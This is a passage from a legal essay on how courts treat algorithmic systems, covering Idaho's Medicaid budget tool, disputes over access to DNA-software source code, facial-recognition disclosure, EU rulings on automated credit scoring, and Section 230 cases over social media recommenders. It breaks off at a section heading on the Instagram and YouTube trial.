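The dispute over Idaho's Medicaid program shows what a government's records can reveal when it has to open them. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho to live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. An assessor records each person's needs, and a spreadsheet uses them to calculate an annual budget. For one woman, called K.C. in the court papers, the spreadsheet started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and then adjusted the total for her other needs.

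In 2011 the state cut many of these budgets without explaining why. The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page that officials called the reasons "trade secrets". The participants sued in January 2012. Judge B. Lynn Winmill stopped the cuts with a preliminary injunction, which lasts while a case continues, and the state had to let participants copy the documents behind their budgets. A federal appeals court upheld his decision in 2015.

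By the time of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the participants' lawyers knew how the state had built its tool. The state had started with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 that were plainly wrong. One of the remaining records gave a participant a budget of $24 million. After further losses, the statistical software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the original number, and these underrepresented one region of the state.

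The state argued that the sample was still large enough to be statistically significant. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were unknown ones too, and that quality control was poor. The state's staff estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, and nobody had checked how many people this affected. When the state argued that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, Winmill wrote that "averages do not negate specifics". Employees had once reviewed budgets by hand, and 62% of those budgets went up. This suggests that a person could correct many of the tool's errors, though 62% isn't its overall error rate if people with strong grounds were more likely to get a review.

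The state had since abolished those reviews, and an appeal was a poor substitute. Participants had to show that they needed more money for their "health and safety", a phrase that no regulation defined, and if they failed, nobody told them why. Almost 39% of participants had no guardian or conservator. A few points in the booklet in which the assessor scored a participant's abilities could change the budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the booklet but could not copy it or use it as evidence, because its publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, feared losing sales.

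Winmill applied the *Mathews* test and found that both the unreliable tool and the appeal process violated due process. He thought the publisher's interest did not justify the ban on the booklet, since the state could release only the scoring pages, under a protective order limiting who could see them and what those people could do with them. He ordered the state to define its standard, give reasons for refusals, find a competent helper for each participant, and write a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. He went further than the Houston ruling by considering whether the budgets met people's needs as well as whether the state had calculated them correctly.

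The participants won on summary judgment, except on the question of how to repair the tool, which the experts still disputed. The parties settled, and in January 2017 Winmill approved the state's promise to build a new one. According to the Idaho Legislature (2026), the state planned to start using the new tool in June 2022, but that spring the participants' lawyers raised new concerns.

The state's chosen replacement raised the secrecy problem again, because the assessment's publisher did not allow participants to see the user's manual. Lutz (2023), in *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, reports that Magistrate Judge Candy Dale told the state to disclose the manual to people appealing their budgets or find another vendor. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps carry out a court's orders, to speed things up. Disclosure had exposed the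 old tool's faults within a few years, but the ACLU of Idaho's page, last updated in November 2025, reports that the state still had no fair replacement.

### Pickett and the code behind a DNA match

Criminal defendants risk prison, so they have a stronger claim to check software than teachers or benefit recipients do. But most courts have refused to let them read the code of TrueAllele, the DNA program in *Chubbs* and *Wakefield*. The main exception is *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), from the Appellate Division of the New Jersey Superior Court.

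In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. The officers chased and arrested Corey Pickett and another man, and found a revolver and a ski mask along Pickett's route. Ordinary DNA analysis connected Pickett to the mask, but the samples from the gun were too poor to analyze that way. The program TrueAllele identified him as a source of DNA on both.

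The state asked for a *Frye* hearing on TrueAllele, and Mark Perlin, its creator, testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defense asked for the source code, and the trial judge refused.

Judge Fasciale, writing for the appeal court, reversed that order. He objected to the validation studies the state relied on, though not to validation studies in general. He found that these studies, nearly all by the developer or law enforcement bodies, could not show whether the software carried out its methods correctly, as Pickett wanted to check. In 2016 a council of scientists advising the US president had recommended that independent evaluators examine both whether the methods behind such programs are valid and whether the software carries them out correctly. Nobody outside the company had made the second check on TrueAllele. Fasciale also held that computer scientists were among the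 experts whose acceptance mattered under *Frye*. New York's highest court took the opposite view a year later in *Wakefield*.

Two computer scientists who filed a brief in the case, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, explained why good test results might not settle the matter. A bridge that holds ten tons will also hold nine, but software can handle one sample correctly and fail on a similar one that triggers a different instruction. Tests therefore provide little evidence of how the software will handle samples unlike those already tried.

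The company had offered to let Pickett's expert read the code, but only at a time and place it chose, under supervision and on camera. He could take notes by hand but could not search, copy or run the code, and he would automatically owe $1 million for any breach. Perlin himself estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, so the expert could have inspected only a small part of the code.

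The defense instead proposed that the code stay on a computer supplied by the company, but that the expert be allowed to use other software on it and take screenshots of relevant lines. Nobody with a commercial interest in a competing product could see the code, the parties would file everything under seal, and a violation could bring civil and criminal penalties.

The appeal court held that Pickett was entitled to the code and its supporting documents, including records of tests, design, bugs and changes, under an appropriate protective order. These records matter because they can tell a reviewer where to look. The right is not automatic. A defendant has to show a "particularized need", and the judge considers:

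- whether there is a rational basis for the request, including what the defense expert says about it
- how specific the request is
- how a court can protect the company's secrets
- anything else particular to the case

*Chubbs* had used similar words to refuse access. Pickett's expert, Nathaniel Adams, could meet the standard because he had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs and could describe the kinds of faults he would look for.

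### What the audit of FST found

One of those programs was the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner developed and used in thousands of prosecutions. In 2016 a federal judge in *United States v. Johnson* ordered the office to give the defense the program's code. Adams found that the program did not follow the method described in its validation studies. As Cen and colleagues explain, it left out locations on the genome that carried little information, which nobody could have learned from the published method. The omission tended to overstate the evidence against a suspect.

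A likelihood ratio below one counts in the suspect's favor. Suppose five locations give a combined ratio of 1,000 and a sixth gives 0.5. The correct product is 500. If the program drops the sixth location as uninformative, it reports 1,000, and the report does not show that it discarded evidence for the defense.

The New Jersey judges treated the audit as proof that FST was unreliable, and the medical examiner's office stopped using FST. On its own, the audit supports only the narrower claim that a program can pass validation and appear in peer-reviewed articles while doing something its developers never described. It does not establish how many defendants would have had a materially different result, and most of the opinion's discussion of consequences comes from briefs by groups on the defense side. Some of these groups' other claims are disputed. Heimdahl and Matthews counted at least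 13 coding faults in STRmix and said that one had required new ratios in 24 cases. The developer of STRmix (2021) published a reply saying that several of the briefs contained incorrect statements about its software.

Perlin rejected the idea that anyone needs source code to judge a program. He told Forensic Magazine that people learn about a car by driving it, not from its blueprints, and said, "Lawyers read, scientists test" (*Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*). A test drive does show more about most cars than the blueprints would, but testing can miss a fault. A tester who didn't know about FST's hidden rule, for example, would have had no particular reason to choose samples that exposed it. Reading the code can suggest what to test, and the test can then show how much a fault matters.

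### Facial recognition in New Jersey

New Jersey's judges next had to apply *Pickett* to facial recognition, which usually does rely on neural networks. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), detectives investigating a robbery had identified the defendant as a suspect by running a photograph through facial recognition software. Arteaga asked for 13 items, and an expert explained in a detailed declaration why the defense needed them. The appeal court ordered the state to produce them all. They included the source code, but most concerned how the system performed and what the police had done with it: error rates, the original and edited photographs, the full list of candidates with their scores, details of the database, and the analyst's notes and qualifications.

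Other defendants then asked for the same 13 items, and in June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court limited such requests in *State v. Tybear Miles*. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had shown an informant video of people nearby. The informant knew one man as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name, and they ran his profile picture through a facial recognition system. In one search, Miles came eighth on a list of ten. His sister and a former girlfriend later picked him out in images from before the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

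The prosecution argued that the search was irrelevant because it was only an investigative tool and the jury would never hear about it. Fasciale, by then a justice of the Supreme Court, wrote for a unanimous court and rejected that argument. The state had to identify the software, its version, its known error rates, the database and the operator, and disclose the photographs it had used and the candidates the search returned. Miles could use this material to question the identifications, criticize the investigation, or suggest that one of the seven people ranked above him was the man in the picture.

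But the justices reversed the part of the order that required release of the source code. The trial judge had ordered it only because the court in *Arteaga* had, without asking whether Miles needed it, and Miles's lawyer had told the justices, "I don't know that the source code is totally relevant to me." They left Miles free to ask again with a better record.

This two-step approach eases a problem that Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22", in which litigants must explain what is wrong with a system before they can get the information needed to find out. The defendant first gets basic facts about the search, which may give an expert grounds for requesting more. These facts may also be more useful than the code. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief in the case, explained that facial recognition systems find similar faces rather than matches, and that police may set the similarity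 threshold low enough to fill the list of candidates. A defendant can challenge that setting without understanding the network that compares the faces.

### What European courts require

European law also covers private companies, which American due process does not. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15 entitles the person affected to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

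In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare and tax fraud, without needing these rules. SyRI combined government records and flagged people for investigation, mostly in poorer neighborhoods, without telling them. The government kept the risk model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise change their behavior to avoid detection. The two sides disagreed about whether the system used deep learning, and the judges could not find out.

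The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but held that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They found that its safeguards were too weak for such a large intrusion and that nobody could verify how the system worked. As in Houston, the government did not have to disclose its model but had to stop using it. This was a judgment after full argument, not a preliminary ruling, and the government did not appeal.

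The EU Court of Justice ruled on private credit scores in *SCHUFA* (December 2023). A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's leading credit agency, gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that the bank had made the decision. The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If only the refusal counted as a decision, neither company would have to explain the score, since the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

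In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice clarified what such a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her a poor risk. The court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data to reach that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not use either to challenge the decision. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

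They also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret has to show it to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. A national law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

The European and New Jersey approaches therefore let different people check the system. In New Jersey, *Pickett* lets the defendant's own expert study the code. In Europe, the phone customer gets a plain explanation, and a judge or regulator may be the only outsider who sees what it is based on. A plain explanation is much more useful than access to code for somebody without a lawyer. But a judge reading a formula alone would probably not have noticed the omitted locations in FST, and a customer has no obvious way to tell whether a clear explanation is true.

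### When the code explains little

The main objection to all these rulings is that they would help a person very little if the system were a neural network. Adams could find a rule in FST because a programmer had written it. Nobody writes a network's weights, so reading them would not reveal a rule of that kind.

Governments could provide much of what the courts ordered without explaining how their systems reached a result. In Idaho, the damaging evidence was about missing records and tests that nobody had done, and a neural network trained on those records would have had the same defects. The Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to verify a calculation. An expert with the weights and the right data can rerun a network and confirm its output without being able to explain it, so a district could probably satisfy the Houston ruling with a model that nobody understood. Whether such a check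 is enough depends on whether the complaint is that the system malfunctioned or that it worked as intended and was still wrong about the person.

Deeks thinks judges should insist on explanations and work out case by case what counts as an explanation. A judge deciding a sentence needs a different explanation from a defendant contesting it or an agency defending a new regulation, and it would be hard to write a statute in advance that covers them all. She argues that if judges start asking for explanations, agencies will demand explainable systems to survive lawsuits, and developers will build them. She also wants public institutions to have a say in choices that have mostly been left to private companies. She concedes that explanations can be expensive and can expose trade secrets.

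This approach only works if courts keep deciding cases, but the Houston and Idaho cases both settled. In *Loomis*, the justices let judges use COMPAS scores without requiring an explanation of the formula. Explanations of a neural network can also be misleading. Deeks notes that an "explanation" can be an approximation that people can understand. An approximation that describes a model well in general may still be wrong about the applicant who is suing.

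Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people need rights to evidence more than they need explanations. A loan applicant who is told she was rejected for having too little credit history understands the decision but can't tell whether it was correct. Stewart would let her submit altered versions of her application and see whether the outcome changes. If she adds five years of credit history and the system still rejects her, the stated reason was at best incomplete. The company would not have to reveal its code or weights, and in sensitive fields a licensed representative could run the tests for her.

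This resembles the chance that the controllers in *Banks* were entitled to, to test the sample themselves. It also goes further than *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, where the company could choose which changes to describe, because the applicant would choose the changes herself and could check the company's account against the results.

Stewart supports the proposal with a survey of 168 legal disputes over automated decisions in 19 countries. Among the 120 that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who got none succeeded in one of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, this gap is weak evidence of what access would do for the people who now lack it. Lawyers tend to bring and pursue cases in which they already have something to show. Stewart also coded all the cases alone, and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make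 specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for plaintiffs with strong cases. In six cases against online platforms, the plaintiffs had full access and still lost because Section 230 protected the companies.

The right to run tests lets a person see how a system responds to different inputs, but not how it should respond. A teacher in Houston could have learned that two more successful pupils would have saved her job without learning whether the score reflected anything about her teaching. To show that, she would need outcomes for many teachers, which only the district and SAS could supply. The tests also would not satisfy Sarid and Ben-Zvi, because a person who finds out by experiment what a system reacts to has still not received a reason from the government that used it.

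## Judges who treat a recommender as a neutral tool

Judges in the cases about scores and DNA software at least asked how well the software worked. Lawsuits over recommender systems, which choose and rank what each user sees, often end before anyone asks that question. Plaintiffs usually say that a platform steered a killer or a victim toward dangerous material. Many judges reply that the platform only supplied a tool that treats all material alike, so responsibility lies with whoever posted it. Judges mean different things when they call such a tool "neutral".

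### How a recommender learns

A large platform has far more posts than its staff could sort by hand, so it trains a model to predict what each user will do. It trains the model on records of past behavior, such as which videos people opened, how long they watched, and what they liked or skipped. A typical model represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until its predictions fit the records. If the same people tend to watch two videos, the numbers for those videos end up close together, so the model can group extremist videos without any label for extremism.

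When someone opens the app, the system predicts how she would respond to each of many candidates and combines the predictions into a score. A simple version is:

score = (chance of a like × weight of a like) + (chance of a comment × weight of a comment)

Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a user will like a cooking video and a 2% chance that she will comment on it. For an angry political video, it predicts a 5% chance of a like and a 10% chance of a comment. If likes and comments each have a weight of one, the cooking video wins by 0.22 to 0.15. If the company decides that a comment is worth five likes, the political video wins by 0.55 to 0.30. Her reaction then becomes new training data.

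This system is neutral in the sense that it applies the same rule to all content and no employee chose the political video for her. But employees did choose the weights, and the system may still favor harmful items. If people comment more on hateful posts, a formula that rewards comments will promote hateful posts, even if nobody intended that and nothing in the code refers to hate. To find out whether the system favors harmful items, the company has to compare what it shows people with what they would see under another formula.

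### The test under Section 230

Congress passed Section 230 in response to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*, a 1995 New York case. Under New York law, a publisher was liable for a libel it printed, while a distributor was liable only if it knew the material was defamatory. Judge Keenan (2025) recounts in *M.P. v. Meta Platforms Inc* that the New York court held the online service Prodigy to be a publisher because it screened messages on its bulletin boards. Under that ruling, a service would have been safer if it screened nothing.

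Congress responded that no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. Courts break this into three questions:

- whether the defendant provides or uses an interactive computer service
- whether the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of the information
- whether someone else provided the information

The defendant is protected if all three conditions hold. Platforms easily meet the first, so plaintiffs contest the other two. They may argue that they are suing over a product's design, not publication. They may also argue that a platform helps develop what it recommends and is therefore a content provider, which the statute defines to include anyone responsible even "in part" for the "creation or development" of information.

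The phrase "neutral tools" became important through *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), though it does not appear in Section 230 itself. The Ninth Circuit considered a site that matched people looking for shared housing. It held that the statute did not protect the site for making users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, and then matching them on the answers, but did protect it for providing a blank box in which users could write whatever they liked.

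### Force and Dyroff

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives said that Facebook's algorithms had brought Hamas's material to users who were likely to sympathize with it. The Second Circuit held that Facebook was still a publisher when it used algorithms to match other people's posts to a user's interests. It reasoned that the algorithms applied objective factors to any content, whether about "soccer, Picasso, or plumbers". Neutrality here means applying the same rule to all content. The majority did not ask whether that rule gave Hamas's material more reach than other content.

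Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part. He imagined an acquaintance who reads everything you and another author have written, then calls to say that the two of you would get along. Katzmann argued that you might call this acquaintance a matchmaker, but not the publisher of the other author's books. He thought it "strains the English language" to describe Facebook's suggestions of friends, groups and events as publishing, because Facebook was "proactively creating networks of people". The Supreme Court declined to hear the plaintiffs' appeal in 2020.

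*Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019) concerned Experience Project, a site where anonymous users joined groups about things they had in common. Wesley Greer used it to ask where he could buy heroin in Jacksonville, Florida, and the site emailed him about a dealer's post. He bought heroin that turned out to contain fentanyl, and it killed him. His mother said the site mined posts for data and steered users toward drug-related groups.

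The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected the site, describing recommendations and notifications as "tools meant to facilitate the communication and content of others". Here too, neutrality meant applying a uniform rule, since the site offered the same features to someone looking for heroin as to someone with a harmless hobby. Unlike the site in *Roommates.com*, it had not required anyone to post anything unlawful.

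The Ninth Circuit has kept to this approach. In 2025 it relied on *Dyroff* in *Doe v. Grindr* to protect a dating app that had matched a 15-year-old boy with adult men. According to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, two women have asked the full court to rehear their suit, in which they partly blame Facebook's algorithms for the loss of their villages in the genocide of Myanmar's Rohingya Muslims. Meta, Facebook's owner, opposes the request.

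### Taamneh and the question Gonzalez left open

The Supreme Court's best-known description of a recommender comes from *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which was not decided under Section 230. In 2017 an Islamic State gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. One victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial help to a terrorist attack. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for a unanimous Court, described the algorithms as "agnostic as to the nature of the content" because they matched any content with any user likely to view it. He wrote that after setting them up, the companies had at most "stood back and watched".

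Thomas relied on both the uniform rule and the absence of human choice, and these were good reasons for the question he had to decide, which was whether the companies had consciously taken part in an attack. A company that pays no attention to what its system promotes has not consciously taken part. But inattention is a poor defense to negligence, because it is often what makes a defendant careless.

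The family of Nohemi Gonzalez, an American student killed in the 2015 Islamic State attacks in Paris, made a similar claim about YouTube's recommendations. The justices took *Gonzalez v. Google* to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations. At the hearing, Justice Elena Kagan said that she and her colleagues were "not like the nine greatest experts on the Internet". In a short unsigned opinion, the justices found that the complaint seemed to fail under *Taamneh* and sent the case back without interpreting Section 230.

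### The Charleston and Buffalo shootings

Lower courts have had to answer the question themselves. In June 2015 Dylann Roof murdered nine people, including the Reverend Clementa Pinckney, at a historically Black church in Charleston, South Carolina. Pinckney's daughter, who was there, sued Facebook. She said it promoted divisive posts, including racist and extremist ones, because they held users' attention and so brought in advertising revenue. She also said that it had recommended extremist groups, which Roof joined.

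The Fourth Circuit had to assume that all of this was true, so it could not treat Facebook's algorithm as neutral toward harmful material. Keenan did not need it to be neutral. She held that Section 230 barred the claims because they challenged the way Facebook sorts, arranges and distributes other people's posts. She compared this to newspaper editors, who are not expected to be neutral, deciding what goes on the front page.

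Keenan also found that the complaint failed to connect Facebook to the murders closely enough under South Carolina law. Meta (2025) pointed to that separate ground when it opposed an appeal to the Supreme Court. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Bid to Sue Meta Over Church Shooting* (2025) reports that the justices declined to hear the appeal that October, which ended the suit. Their refusal does not mean they endorsed the lower court's reading of Section 230.

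In May 2022 a teenager shot 13 people, killing ten, at a supermarket in a mostly Black neighborhood of Buffalo, New York. Survivors and relatives said that social media companies had addicted him and fed him racist and violent material. The trial judge let the claims proceed, but an appeals court reversed 3–2. In *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Justice Lindley followed *Force* and the Charleston ruling. He accepted a description of recommendation algorithms as "simply tools" for publishing, and added that any ranking reflects an editorial judgment about what users may want to see first.

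A tool that is indifferent to content does not make judgments about it, so calling a recommender a neutral tool fits awkwardly with saying that the company makes editorial judgments through it. Lindley thought the companies won either way. He reasoned that if a recommendation is still someone else's speech, Section 230 applies, and that if it is the company's own speech, as the Third Circuit had held in *Anderson v. TikTok*, the First Amendment protects it.

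New York's highest court upheld the dismissal on November 23, 2026, in an unsigned majority opinion of under 1,000 words, but it did not adopt Lindley's reasoning for the platforms with recommenders. Goldman (2026) explains in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* that the majority applied Section 230 only to Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, because the complaints never specified those services' addictive features. The claims against Meta, Google and Reddit failed because the gunman's actions were "so extraordinary" that they broke the chain of causation.

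The companies won by four votes to three, according to WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting* (2026). Judge Caitlin Halligan voted with the majority, but she agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies designed addictive products. She also doubted that the court's older test, under which Section 230 protects "traditional editorial functions", could settle whether the law covers what modern platforms do. Whether Section 230 protects a recommender in New York is now less certain than it was under Lindley's ruling.

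### Deciding from the complaint

The judges in *Force*, *Dyroff*, *Taamneh* and both shooting cases ruled on motions to dismiss. They had no training data, ranking formula, internal test results or sworn testimony from an engineer. They learned about the systems from complaints by people who had never seen inside them, supplemented by briefs and general knowledge. In the Buffalo case, the description of the algorithms as "tools" came from a brief by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and no witness had tested it.

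Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the opinion in *Taamneh* but wrote separately that the Court's description of the algorithms rested on the allegations in these complaints, and that a different record might lead to a different result. Later courts should therefore be cautious about citing the Court's word "agnostic" as a finding about how recommenders work.

Lindley considered it essential to decide the Section 230 question early, because a company that wins only after years of discovery has already lost much of what the statute was supposed to give it. But in August 2026, according to Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins*, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 can be a defense to liability but does not give immunity from a lawsuit, so Meta could not appeal before trial. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, a series of posts on the technology site Techdirt,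 object that the statute's main benefit is getting rid of bogus cases as early as possible. Judges in the Ninth Circuit can still dismiss complaints under Section 230, but when they refuse, more companies will have to produce evidence.

That evidence might be damaging. In 2021 Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* that Facebook had begun in 2017 to count an emoji reaction as worth five likes. Its own data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation or toxic material. When Facebook later cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were no less active. Facebook had applied the same formula to every post, and the harmful preference came from a weight it could change. This shows that a company can measure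 and reduce such a preference, though it does not show what Roof or the Buffalo gunman saw.

Proof of this kind would not have overcome Section 230 in the Charleston suit, because Keenan had already assumed that Facebook favored extremist posts. It probably would not have changed the outcome in *Force* either, since a formula that learned to promote Hamas could still apply the same factors to everything. The outcome in *Dyroff* is less certain. If the site's records had shown that its system had learned to introduce drug users to dealers, Greer's mother could have argued that it did more than help people communicate. But the system would still have been passing on messages that other people wrote, and the Ninth Circuit might have considered that enough for immunity.

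New facts could undermine the *Taamneh* ruling more easily than the others, because it calls the system "agnostic", which is a claim about how the system behaves. A plaintiff would still need to show that the company knew what the system was doing. If the system had learned to favor terrorist videos and nobody at the company had noticed, the company would not have knowingly helped anyone.

Evidence could also matter to Lindley's First Amendment argument. He relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court described choosing and organizing other people's speech as expression but did not consider feeds that "respond solely to how users act online". Lindley thought the Buffalo complaints fell outside that exception because they accused the companies of choosing material to maximize engagement. That reading is doubtful because a system can maximize engagement by responding only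 to what users do, as the scoring formula for the cooking and political videos does. Whether the real systems also applied the companies' own content standards is a question of fact, which Lindley answered from the complaints alone.

### Whether liability for ranking is liability for speech

The best defense of these rulings holds even if recommenders are not neutral. A platform with millions of posts has to put something first, and even showing the newest posts first is a way of ranking them. Lindley argued that if a company lost its protection by ranking posts, it would be liable for every defamatory post it displayed, which is the result Congress passed Section 230 to prevent. He did not see how a company could be a publisher in a libel suit but not in a product-defect suit over the same facts.

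If companies were liable for what they recommend, they would remove lawful material. Suppose that one controversial post in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs $100,000 to defend. The expected cost is ten cents per post, and if a typical post earns less than that in advertising, the company saves money by hiding the whole category. The loss falls mainly on the people who wanted to write or read those posts. The Buffalo plaintiffs conceded that the racist material the gunman saw was constitutionally protected. A verdict against the companies for recommending it would therefore have given them a reason to suppress speech that the government could not ban.

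The Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a summary of its brief in the Buffalo case, warns that excluding all recommendation algorithms from Section 230 would be devastating for free speech online. The institute would withdraw protection only if a platform materially contributes to the alleged illegality by doing more than amplifying speech. It would also let people sue over harmful design or engineering decisions that a court can separate from publication. A platform whose system learned to favor violent posts would probably still be protected, because the system only amplifies what others wrote. TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms* goes further and treats autoplay and infinite scroll as editorial decisions too.

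The two dissenters on Lindley's court, Justices Nowak and Bannister, thought much of the case was not about speech. The plaintiffs had proposed better age checks and parental controls, time limits that users could set for themselves, and an end to notifications that wake children at night. A company could do all this without removing any posts. Nowak also rejected the comparison with a newspaper. An editor produces one edition that everyone can read, whereas these systems show puppies to one person and white nationalist material to another, and neither knows what the other is seeing. He thought choosing material for each person could count as helping to develop it, in which case Section 230 would not apply.

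He also argued that if the First Amendment barred every claim that touches on expression, nobody could sue a manufacturer for leaving out a warning or a doctor for failing to explain the risks of an operation. Some other judges now share his doubts. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms that predict what users will find interesting are not protected speech.

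Nowak's argument works better for notifications than for the feed, and he accepted that claims about autoplay and endless feeds involve other people's content at least tangentially. His argument also doesn't establish how the addictive features led to the murders. Lindley observed that nobody could plausibly claim that the gunman would have killed Black people if he had been addicted to cat videos. The plaintiffs' lawyers, Gupta Wessler (2026), argued on appeal that the platforms were addictive regardless of content and that this was enough to plead causation. But addiction alone made the shooting hard to explain, and the more the plaintiffs relied on the racist videos to explain it, the closer their case came to a claim about publishing.

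A user who says autoplay and late-night notifications damaged her own health doesn't have to show that any particular post caused the harm. The majority in New York's highest court limited its ruling to cases in which the addictive features allegedly harmed the shooter and not the plaintiffs directly. Halligan had "little doubt" that a young user could connect a platform's design to her own mental health.

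## Judges who treat a system's behavior as the company's own

By the time Halligan wrote that, a jury in Los Angeles had awarded $6 million to a young woman who blamed the design of Instagram and YouTube for her addiction to social media. The judge in her case, Carolyn Kuhl, asked what the companies had built and whether it had hurt someone, much as a judge would if a car's brakes had failed. She did not ask whether the software treated all posts alike.

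Judges who take this approach reason that the company made the decisions that mattered. It chose what the system would learn to maximize, what data it would learn from and when to release it. It could have picked another objective or tested for longer, and it earns the money when the system works. A court can establish all of this without inspecting the system. The company's engineers may not know why a network ranked one video above another, but they know they trained it to maximize watch time.

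On this view, a company cannot avoid responsibility for its system's behavior just because nobody understands the system. If it could, companies would have a reason to build systems that nobody understands. A company that releases software whose behavior it cannot predict has taken a risk with other people's safety, and a court can ask whether it took enough care.

Attributing a system's behavior to a company does not settle the case. A bus company answers for its drivers, but an injured passenger still has to prove that the driver was careless and that the crash caused the injury. Judges have treated a system's output as the company's speech, the system as something the company designed, and the system as acting or speaking on the company's behalf. The choice among these approaches affects what the injured person has to prove and which defenses the company keeps.

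### TikTok's feed as TikTok's speech

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's main feed, the For You Page, showed her a video of the Blackout Challenge, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She copied it and died. Her mother, Tawainna Anderson, sued for negligence and strict product liability. She said TikTok knew that its algorithm was recommending the challenge to children and that several had died. A trial judge dismissed the suit under Section 230, but the Third Circuit revived the claims about the algorithm in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024).

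Judge Patty Shwartz based her opinion on *Moody v. NetChoice*, which the Supreme Court had decided eight weeks earlier. Platforms' trade groups had sued to block Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could remove or demote posts. The Court treated a platform's selecting and ordering of posts by its own standards as its own protected expression. Shwartz applied this reasoning to TikTok. Section 230 covers only information "provided by another", so if the feed is TikTok's own expression, TikTok can't say that somebody else provided it.

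Her ruling has limits. *Moody* did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior, and TikTok conceded that the algorithm described in Anderson's complaint was not one of these, because it also used a child's age and other details. Shwartz added that TikTok might have seemed more like a repository for other people's videos if Nylah had found the challenge by searching for it. She and her colleagues knew the algorithm only from the complaint.

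Judge Paul Matey agreed with much of the result but relied on what TikTok knew. He would have kept Section 230's protection for hosting the videos and removed it for knowingly distributing and recommending videos that the company knew could be harmful. A plaintiff would have to prove more under his approach than under Shwartz's, because she would have to show what people at the company had learned about the videos.

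The step from the First Amendment to Section 230 is open to doubt. A newspaper that prints readers' letters expresses itself through its selection while also publishing what other people wrote, and a feed can do both too. Shwartz acknowledged that her ruling might conflict with *Force*, *Dyroff* and an earlier decision of her own court, but noted that all three came before *Moody*. *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit* (Goldman, 2024) attacks the ruling. *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (McBrien, 2024) supports the outcome but criticizes how the judges reached it.

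The reasoning could also favor platforms that take less care. Suppose one platform programs its feed to demote choking videos, while another only predicts what each user will watch. The first has applied its own standards, so under *Anderson* its feed is its own speech and it loses Section 230 protection. The second could argue that it keeps the protection because its algorithm responds only to users. Congress passed Section 230 to correct a similar situation created by the *Prodigy* ruling. A plaintiff could answer that choosing to maximize watch time is also a standard, and the Third Circuit did not decide how it would treat the second platform.

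Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, asked in a separate opinion what would happen if a platform's owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. If the model determines what is hateful, it is unclear whether any person has made the kind of choice that the First Amendment protects.

Anderson's mother still had to overcome a First Amendment defense. If the feed is TikTok's speech, TikTok can argue that a jury may not punish it for that speech. Lindley used *Anderson* this way in the Buffalo case. The Third Circuit removed one defense but did not say how far the First Amendment defense extends.

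### The trial over Instagram and YouTube

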